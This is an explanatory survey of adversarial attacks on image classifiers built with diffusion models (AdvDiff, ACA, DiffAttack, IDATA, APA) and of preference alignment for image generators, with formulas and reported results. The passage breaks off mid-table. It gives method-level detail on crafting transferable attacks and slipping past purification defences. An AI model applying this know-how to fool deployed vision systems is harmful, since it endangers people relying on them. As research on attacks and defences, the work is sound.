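# Adversarial Image Generation with Diffusion Models as Preference Alignment

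## What is an unrestricted adversarial example, and how does a diffusion model make an image?

Adversarial image generation means creating pictures that a computer vision model gets wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input designed to fool the model, though a person would still judge it correctly. Researchers first made such images by adding faint noise to photographs. More recently, many have used diffusion models, the generators behind systems such as Stable Diffusion. These models turn random noise into a realistic picture over a series of small steps. They can also redraw a photograph with slightly different fur, light or background, and some of these versions fool a classifier.

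Preference alignment developed separately from adversarial attacks, but on the same generators. It adjusts a pretrained generator so that its outputs score higher on a stated preference, most often people's taste in pictures or the match between a picture and its caption. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its method, Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), steers the generator toward what an attacker would prefer, which is an altered picture that stays close to the original and fools classifiers.

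### Small changes under a norm limit

The literature has no single agreed definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a broad one, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to make a model err. Most early work used something narrower. It started from a photograph $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and allowed only a change $\delta$ below a fixed size, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows. Two measures of size are common:

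$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. A limit of 8/255 lets each value in an 8-bit image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so an attacker under an L2 limit can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

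Why changes this faint should matter is easiest to see in a linear classifier, the case with which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "dog" when the sum is above zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let a certain photograph score +3, which a logistic model converts to 95% confidence in "dog". The attacker now lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. One such adjustment moves the score by about 0.00004. All of them push the same way, however, and together they come to

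$$\tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

The score drops from +3 to −2.9, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 95% to 5%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.015. In general, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each pixel value, $m$ is the average weight size and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the L-infinity size of the change stays the same.

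Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. (These digit images have only 784 pixels, so the change per pixel has to be bigger, but people still read them without difficulty.) For deep networks, which are not linear, they took the gradient of the classification loss $J$ with respect to the image and moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

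$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way. It is less clear that deep networks fail because they are close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The arithmetic above, which is exact for a linear model, is only an intuition for a deep one, though the gradient attack works on both.

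The assumption that small changes preserve meaning does not always hold. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22. Random noise of the same L2 size left the original animals clearly visible. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its answer if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They edited digits by hand within that limit until people read a different number. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images, because it kept its original answer when it should have changed it.

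### Dropping the limit

If a small norm does not guarantee the same label, a large one does not rule it out either. A stop sign in a different font and size is still a stop sign. With that example Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the norm from the definition altogether. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label people give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

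$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{\, x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

The older, norm-limited examples are a subset of unrestricted ones. The formula doesn't require a starting photograph, and Song and colleagues generated their images from scratch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier type of generator. They produced 1,000 images for each handwritten digit and kept only those that the classifier got wrong. One classifier they attacked had a certificate guaranteeing that changes of at most 0.1 per pixel could fool it on no more than 5.8% of images. Of the digits generated against it, 88.8% were valid attacks. This didn't violate the certificate, which covered only small changes to existing images.

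In the other 11.2% of cases, the generator had been told to draw a particular digit, such as a 1, but people did not read the result as that digit, so the classifier had made no mistake. For the digit 1 alone, only 57.3% of the images were valid. Song and colleagues checked this by showing every image to five paid workers and taking the majority answer. The difficulty with unrestricted examples is that people have to check what each image shows, whereas under a norm limit the experimenter can copy the label from the original photograph.

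In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest with a stricter rule. Defenders would submit a model that either answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers could send any picture. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed one of the two and the model confidently named the other.

APA and its closest relatives start from an existing photograph $x$. Jiang and colleagues want an altered image $x_{adv}$ that a hidden classifier mislabels but that is still "naturally similar to $x$". No formula computes that similarity. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) makes it testable with three conditions: the label people most often give is the same before and after the change, the model gets the altered image wrong, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks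 differs from that of untouched images by no more than a set tolerance. In the study, 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with a tolerance of 0.2. None of the six published attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, met the tolerance. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, and that attack fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. The classifier had been trained to resist small changes, which may have forced cruder edits than the original papers show.

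Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect at every step of an optimisation, so an attack has to use an automatic measure of similarity instead. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect measure, one that always places images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so if attackers had one, defenders could use it too.

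### Three altered dogs

Take a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels correctly, and suppose that after each of the following edits it answers "cat".

**The dog has a different colour.** If recolouring moves each pixel value by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 size of the change is about 78, four times what it took to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple. A norm limit would therefore exclude the picture, even though it still shows a dog and so meets the label condition. Whether the picture looks natural depends on the colour. A brown coat in place of a black one would look natural, but a green one would not, though everybody would still call the animal a dog. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the green dog is a content-preserving change but not a non-suspicious input. In the ratings collected by Fazlija and colleagues, even an attack that draws its colours from a realistic distribution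 averaged −1.7, close to "definitely modified". Recolouring can also break the label condition. ImageNet, the standard collection of test photographs, divides dogs into breeds, and coat colour helps distinguish some of them, so a recoloured Irish setter may no longer count as an Irish setter.

An attack can leave the dog untouched and change the background from a lawn to a beach. People still answer "dog", and the picture can look real, so the definition of Song and colleagues covers it. It fits the APA objective less well, because Jiang and colleagues want differences from the original to be minimal and semantically negligible, and this change is neither. If the new background contains a boat and the classifier answers "boat", the attacker has only added a second correct answer. Fazlija and colleagues rule this out by assuming exactly one correct label per image, and they chose test photographs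 that show a single ImageNet object.

**The dog is altered until people disagree about it.** A fairly small change to the pixels can be enough. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) changed animal photographs by an L2 distance of at most 30 and showed each for a fifth of a second to people who then chose among nine categories. About 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. When the change was aimed at a particular new category, people picked that category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The changes had a large effect when guided by a network trained to resist small attacks, but very little when guided by an ordinary one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that such changes influence people as well as machines.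 *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steered a diffusion model directly toward images that two classifiers label differently. This produced digits that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5, and animals that some saw as a cat and others as a bird.

Such a picture has no settled true label, and the published rules treat it differently. Suppose three of five people answer "dog", two answer "cat", and the classifier answers "cat". Song and colleagues use a majority vote, so they would label the picture a dog and count the classifier as wrong. The label condition of Fazlija and colleagues also uses the most common answer and gives the same result. Brown and colleagues would discard the picture. Their rule is better for claims about a classifier's failings, because the classifier here agrees with two of the five people.

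### Access, surrogates and the success rate

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and sometimes nothing at all. A black-box attacker usually builds the image against a surrogate model that they can inspect, hoping that the target model will make the same mistake. Transferability is how often this happens. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

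The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test images that the model under attack misclassifies. For a set $A$ of adversarial images $x_i^{adv}$, each with a true label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The figure means little without the name of the model it refers to. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a basic attack that repeats the gradient step ten times fooled its own surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, another network of the same broad type, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, built on a different design, 7.5% of the time. A single large gradient step did much worse on the surrogate (49.2%)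 but better on both of the others (54.6% and 11.9%). Polishing an image against one model evidently fits it to that model's quirks, which is why so much of the research on transfer, APA included, goes into preventing the fit from becoming too close.

ASR also doesn't account for the label problem. The label $y_i$ is normally that of the original photograph or the one given to the generator, and nobody checks whether people still agree with it. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) describes "flipped-label" failures, in which a generator pushed to make a classifier answer "cat" draws a cat. The classifier is right, but the image still counts as a successful attack and raises the ASR. The ASR of an unrestricted attack is therefore only an upper bound on its true success rate until people have checked the images against their labels.

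### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion as a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it, forming coarse structure first and fine detail later. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image.

An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ first compresses the image $x$ into a latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a much smaller block of numbers. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384. A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns latents back into images.

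To train the model, its developers mix latents with random noise $\epsilon$ (from here on the symbol stands for noise, no longer for a pixel limit). At step $t$ out of $T$ the mixture is

$$z_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for instance, the mixture is 0.8 parts latent and 0.6 parts noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and a text description $c$, and has to predict the noise that went in. Training minimises the average squared error of that guess:

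$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Generation starts from pure noise $z_T$ and works backward. The attacks in question use a procedure called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), in which each step has two parts. The network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, or $\hat\epsilon$ for short, first gives a guess at the finished latent,

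$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\right)$$

and the procedure then mixes the same noise back in at the next, lower level:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\epsilon$$

For example, if one number in the latent has a clean value of 1 and the noise is 0.5, the mixture at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate of the clean value is (1.1 − 0.3)/0.8 = 1. If it predicts 0.4 instead, the estimate is 1.075, which later steps can correct. After $T$ steps, the decoder turns the last latent into a picture. The sequence of latents from $z_T$ to the last one is called the denoising trajectory.

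DDIM adds no fresh randomness along the way. Once $z_T$ and the text are fixed, so is the picture, and this makes it possible to run the procedure in reverse on a given photograph. DDIM inversion encodes the photograph and climbs from $z_0$ to $z_T$. Each upward step computes $\hat\epsilon$ and $\hat z_0$ from the latent $z_{t-1}$ and then mixes the noise back in at the next, higher level:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon$$

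An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $z_t$, but $z_t$ is not yet known, so the formula uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead. This is a fair approximation if the steps are small, but each step still adds a slight error. To follow the text more closely, Stable Diffusion by default multiplies the prediction made with the text by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction made without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* that this amplification magnifies the errors too. They invert without it, then tune the model's "empty text" input at each step until the amplified process retraces the same path.

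Inversion gives the attacker a $z_T$ that the model turns back into a close copy of the original photograph. Every operation from $z_T$ to the finished picture is differentiable, and so is a surrogate classifier that takes the picture as input. The attacker can therefore compute how a small change in $z_T$ would affect the classifier's loss, move $z_T$ slightly in the direction that raises the loss, generate a new picture and repeat. Diffusion-based attacks such as that of Chen and colleagues adjust this latent, whereas older attacks adjusted pixels. Some of them cap how far $z_T$ may move, much like the norm limit, but Fazlija and colleagues still class them as unrestricted because a short move in the latent can change the pixels by any amount.

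Jiang and colleagues show that an inverted photograph comes back almost intact if $z_T$ is unchanged, but that adding a little noise to $z_T$, especially adversarial noise, can produce a picture that no longer resembles the original, which is a problem for the attacker. APA addresses this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a network's trained weights and learns a small correction to them, stored as the product of two thin matrices, so a matrix of a million weights may need only a few thousand new numbers. Before the attack begins, Jiang and colleagues fit this correction to the one photograph being attacked, so that the generator keeps reproducing the photograph when $z_T$ changes.

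## How were diffusion models used for attacks before the preference framing?

Before APA, researchers had two main ways of attacking classifiers with diffusion models. Guidance methods generate a new image from noise, pushing each denoising step towards an image the classifier gets wrong. Latent methods invert a photograph into a latent and then change that latent. APA is a latent method. Earlier methods of both kinds had to balance resemblance against fooling the classifier, using loss terms and limits on the size of a change.

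### Guiding the sampler

Guidance began as a way to make a generator draw a requested subject. Dhariwal and Nichol proposed classifier guidance in 2021, and it follows from Bayes' rule. Let $x_t$ be the noisy picture at step $t$ and $y$ a label such as "dog". Then

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\; p(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Now take the logarithm of both sides and the gradient with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the picture, so it drops out:

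$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right points towards pictures that are more probable in general. The diffusion model already supplies this term, which equals its predicted noise, negated and divided by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The second term comes from a classifier and points towards pictures to which it assigns a higher probability of being a dog. A generator trained without labels can therefore draw a dog if a classifier guides it.

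In AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues keep this formula but put a wrong label $y_a$ into the classifier's term. The generator receives the true label, "dog", while the classifier under attack supplies the gradient for "cat". Each step first produces an ordinary $x_{t-1}$ and then shifts it:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $s$ sets the strength of the push and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in that step. Dai, Liang and Xiao derive the factor $\sigma_t^2$ in *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*. An ordinary step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Conditioning on the wrong label multiplies that curve by the classifier's probability for "cat". Close to $\mu$, the logarithm of this probability is roughly a straight line with slope $g$, and multiplying a bell curve by $e^{g(x-\mu)}$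 moves its mean to $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$ without changing its width. With $\sigma_t = 0.1$ and a slope of 5, a pixel value moves by 0.05. The straight line is fairly accurate only for small moves, so the method uses many weak pushes. When Dai and colleagues made the push very strong, the pictures had noisy textures.

AdvDiff also adjusts the starting noise, $x_T$. After generating a picture, the method computes how each of the picture's values affects the classifier's probability for the wrong label, adds that gradient to $x_T$ and generates again. The supplement justifies this with another straight-line approximation, between the finished picture and $x_T$. The argument is much weaker here because $x_T$ is almost pure noise and far from the finished picture. The adjustment still raises the success rate, but it lowers image quality somewhat.

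Another weakness is that the classifier under attack was trained on clean photographs, so it cannot recognise much in a very noisy picture. Dai and colleagues found that, as a result, guidance has little effect in the early denoising steps.

With full access to a ResNet-50, AdvDiff fooled it on 99.8% of images and took about nine seconds for each. The images transferred poorly to other models, with 20.5% fooling a ResNet-152 and 17.8% fooling a vision transformer called ViT-B. An untargeted version, which lowers the probability of the true label without aiming for a particular wrong one, raised these figures to 52.0% and 36.0% but made the images worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are closer, rose from 16.2 to 22.8, against 12.3 for the generator without an attack. The untargeted gradient works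 against the generator. When the generator is producing a dog, for example, the gradient steers the image away from whatever the classifier recognises as a dog.

### Changing the latent of a photograph

Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack, usually shortened to ACA after its implementation, Adversarial Content Attack, keeps an original to compare with. Chen and colleagues caption the photograph automatically, invert it to a latent $z_T$, and search for a small change $\delta$ to that latent. If $\Omega$ stands for the whole denoising process, the altered picture is $\bar x = \mathcal{D}(\Omega(z_T + \delta))$, and the attack looks for

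$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \kappa}\; \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(\bar x), y) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{mse}(\bar x, x)$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ grows as the surrogate $f$ assigns less probability to the true label $y$. The second term is the mean squared difference from the original photograph, weighted by $\beta = 0.1$. The limit $\kappa$ is also 0.1, which is small for a latent whose values have a standard deviation of about 1. Chen and colleagues don't change the text inputs, because these preserve the picture's meaning and the quality of its reconstruction.

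To improve $\delta$, the attacker needs the gradient of this objective with respect to $z_T$. The chain rule gives it as a long product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar z_0}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}$$

Every factor after the first requires a backward pass through the denoising network, and the computer has to store the network's intermediate values until that pass is done. With 50 denoising steps this takes more memory than a graphics card has. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with a shortcut they call the skip gradient. They go back to the formula for the clean latent, which subtracts the scaled noise from $z_t$ and divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. If one treats the noise as fixed, the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_t$ is just $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or about 14.58 at the highest noise level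 in Stable Diffusion. All the factors after the first collapse into this constant $\rho$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_T} \approx \rho\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar z_0}$$

The skip gradient is a drastic simplification. The network makes a new noise prediction at every step, and its predictions change when the latent changes. The skip gradient leaves out this dependence and applies the gradient at the finished latent directly to the starting noise, position by position.

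The update itself uses momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal{L}\|_1} \qquad\qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

The operation $\Pi_\kappa$ clips each value of the change to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, and $\eta$ is the step size. ACA sets $\mu$ to 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. Suppose the gradient for one number in the latent is +0.3, then −0.1, then +0.2. The running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the number goes up all three times, whereas without momentum the second round would have lowered it. Chen and colleagues found that momentum clearly improved transfer. Dividing the skip gradient by its size leaves only its direction, so the constant factor 14.58 has no effect on the attack.

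Chen and colleagues tested ACA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Images generated to attack a ResNet-50 also fooled nine other models 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier attack, which changes colours. The gap was largest for transformers (for example, 51.9% compared with 19.8% on Swin-B). Inverting and regenerating the photographs without any attack raised the average error rate only from 6.8% to 7.4%, so inversion alone doesn't account for the result. ACA takes about 125 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, with roughly half of that spent on inversion, while the slowest earlier attack took 19 seconds.

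The evidence on image quality is weaker. Chen and colleagues used automatic scores that rate each image by itself and so cannot show whether an attacked image still resembles the original. The attacked images scored higher than the untouched photographs (56.1 against 52.7 on one scale). This may be because Stable Diffusion produces attractive pictures and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the scoring models were trained on collections that include retouched photographs.

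DiffAttack, another method from 2023, also changes the latent of an inverted photograph, but it works on the generator's attention layers too. According to *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it disturbs the cross-attention that links caption words to regions of the picture, while keeping the self-attention that relates those regions to one another consistent with the original. The aim is to obscure what the picture shows while keeping its layout.

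DiffPGD, also from 2023, updates the pixels directly. In each round it adds some noise to the altered photograph, has a diffusion model remove the noise, and takes the surrogate's gradient from the cleaned result. Changes that the diffusion model would erase as noise therefore contribute nothing to the attack.

### Why latent attacks are hard to control

A change to $z_T$ comes before the picture has any coarse structure, and every later step builds on it, so a limit on the latent is a poor guide to how much the picture will change. Chen and colleagues report that the main subject sometimes changed, and suspect that the automatic captions had described those photographs badly.

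Pan and colleagues measured how far the attacked images drifted from the originals with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network, which is 0 for identical images. For images crafted against a ResNet-50, ACA scored 0.378 and DiffAttack 0.137. One remedy is to invert the photograph only part of the way, so that the latent still contains most of the picture when the attack changes it. Many earlier attacks went only about a tenth of the way. Inverting further improves transfer to other models but makes the result look less like the original. Pan and colleagues' own attack, which has 50 steps, stayed within an LPIPS limit of 0.14 when it changed the latent at step 20 but exceeded the limit at step 24.

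Memory use also grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps the gradient passes through. An attacker could compute an exact gradient over a few steps or, as in ACA, a crude one over all of them.

The objective is also a problem because it combines resemblance and deception in a single score. Suppose one altered picture has a classification loss of 6 and differs from the original by 20 units, while another has a loss of 3.5 and differs by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first scores 4.0 and the second 3.3, so the optimisation favours the first even if the second already fools the classifier. Doubling $\beta$ reverses the order (2.0 against 3.1), but the same weight might leave a photograph that is harder to attack almost unchanged. The classification loss also has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising its score long after the classifier is fooled. Jiang and colleagues, several of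 whom had worked on ACA, blame the conflict between resemblance and deception for unstable optimisation and lost image quality, so APA handles the two in separate stages.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers went on improving both kinds of attack without describing them as preference alignment. On the guidance side, Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, gave AdvDiff's approach something to resemble. The user can supply a reference photograph, and a method called ScoreCAM works out which regions matter most to the classifier when it recognises the true label. The result is a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. At every step ScoreAdv adds noise to the photograph until it matches the current noise level, then blends it with the guided picture $\tilde x_{t-1}$:

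$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot \tilde x_{t-1} + m \odot x^{ref}_{t-1}$$

Where the mask is 0.8, four fifths of the value comes from the photograph. A dog's head might stay close to the original, while guidance can change the grass behind it more. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, the images fooled nine other models 51.2% of the time on average, only slightly more than AdvDiff's 49.7%. The difference was bigger with a VGG-19 as surrogate (50.9% against 43.7%).

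In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) argued that each earlier diffusion attack suits only one set of attack conditions. Their method adds a reconstruction constraint that a user can adapt to different scenarios.

*Latent Transfer Attack* does without denoising altogether. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, encode the photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, change the resulting latent $z$ directly, and decode it. They minimise

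$$-\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(r(\mathcal{D}(z))), y)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \max\big(0,\; |\bar x_i - x_i| - \tau\big)$$

where $r$ is a random resizing and cropping, $n$ is the number of pixel values and $\lambda$ is a weight. The random resizing keeps the attack from depending on one exact image size. The second term is a soft version of the old norm limit, with $\tau$ at 16/255. A pixel value that moves by 10/255 costs nothing, and one that moves by 20/255 pays for the extra 4/255. The method also smooths the latent change at regular intervals to remove fine artefacts.

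With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, Latent Transfer Attack reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.9% over nine models, including the surrogate, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. But its images did not look natural. Eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified, and they accepted as original 91.5% of the untouched photographs, 57.0% of the DiffAttack images and only 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack images. The gap is large, though eight judges are few. Leaving out the smoothing raised the ASR to 98.2% but also raised the LPIPS from 0.235 to 0.381, so even without a long denoising process the attacker has to choose between transfer and resemblance to the original image.

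IDATA goes back to denoising and deals with the memory problem. Pan and colleagues run two copies of the latent, $u$ and $v$, and update them in turn:

$$u_{t-1} = a_t\, u_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(v_t) \qquad\qquad v_{t-1} = a_t\, v_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(u_{t-1})$$

The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ are those of an ordinary DDIM step. Each copy takes its noise prediction from the other, which makes the step exactly reversible. To recover $v_t$, the attack repeats the prediction from $u_{t-1}$, which is still available, subtracts it and divides by $a_t$. It then uses $v_t$ to recover $u_t$ in the same way. A further step, also reversible, mixes the copies slightly for stability. Ordinary DDIM inversion is only approximate. Because IDATA's steps reverse exactly, it can discard the intermediate latents and rebuild each one when the gradient calculation needs it, though this takes extra computation.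 Peak memory fell from 37.9 GB for the same attack without reversible steps to 13.1 GB, while ASR barely changed (67.1% and 67.3%).

IDATA's other addition splits the latent into coarse structure and fine detail and lets the attack change only the coarse part. Pan and colleagues argue that this should help both resemblance and transfer because different classifiers share coarse features. In their test, the restriction improved resemblance, lowering LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143, but did not help transfer, as the average ASR fell from 67.1% to 64.4%.

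The table gives Pan and colleagues' comparison of four diffusion attacks. The ASR and LPIPS columns are for images made on a ResNet-50. The last column is for images made on and tested against a different classifier, Mixer-B, and shows how many percentage points ASR fell when DiffPure processed the images first. DiffPure is a purification defence that adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model in the hope of removing the attack as well.

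| Attack | Average ASR on ten other models | LPIPS | ASR points lost to DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 60.5% | 0.378 | 15.8 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 0.137 | 13.9 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 0.136 | 12.4 |
| IDATA | 62.7% | 0.133 | 6.8 |

IDATA's lead in transfer is small, and ACA still did better on some targets (57.0% against 53.7% on ViT-B). IDATA improves on ACA mainly in resemblance, but DiffAttack and DiffAdvMAP had already achieved nearly all of that improvement. There may be little left to gain on this measure. Shaar and colleagues found an LPIPS of 0.118 for photographs they encoded and decoded without any attack, though with a different version of Stable Diffusion.

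IDATA fooled Mixer-B on 96.4% of images, and each of four purifiers lowered that rate by only 4.9 to 8.0 points. They lowered the rate of one conventional pixel attack by 50 points on average. Purifiers remove fine noise well but have to keep a picture's coarse structure, which is where IDATA makes its changes. Purification also harms ordinary images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, DiffPure raised one classifier's error rate on clean photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%.

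These figures cannot safely be compared across papers. Four papers report how often DiffAttack images made on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B, and the rates are 17.4% (Dai and colleagues), 29.4% (Shaar and colleagues), 35.9% (Huang and Tang) and 51.2% (Pan and colleagues). Part of the spread comes from the test images, since Dai and colleagues attacked generated images and the others attacked photographs. Wang and colleagues also found that some published transfer attacks fail to beat older baselines under a common set-up, and concluded that the original comparisons may not have been fair. The main comparisons in *Latent Transfer Attack* and *IDATA* leave out APA, so they do not show how APA would rank against either attack.

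## How is an image generator aligned with a preference?

Attacks such as ACA have to fool a classifier while preserving the photograph. Preference alignment involves a similar balance, because the developer wants the generator's pictures to score higher on some preference but remain believable. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe how work on chatbots motivated the image methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had already tuned language models towards answers that people prefer, and the image methods kept its objective.

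### The objective and its solution

For a prompt $c$, let $p_{ref}(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the pretrained generator produces image $x$, and let $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the probability after tuning. The reward $r(x,c)$ is a number that stands for the preference. Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, write the RLHF objective as

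$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{ref}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the tuned generator's images. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned generator has moved from the pretrained one:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{ref}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{ref}(x \mid c)}\right]$$

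It is zero if the two generators behave identically, and it grows as the tuned one produces more of the images that the pretrained one rarely produced. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the pretrained generator is penalised, much as ACA's $\beta$ did for moving away from the photograph.

This problem has an exact solution, which is the pretrained distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

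$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{ref}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(x,c)/\beta} \qquad\qquad Z(c) = \sum_x p_{ref}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $p^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\, D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. Tuning cannot change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$, so the objective is highest there.

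Suppose a generator can produce only three images for some prompt:

| Image | Pretrained probability | Reward | Tuned, $\beta = 10$ | Tuned, $\beta = 1$ | Tuned, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
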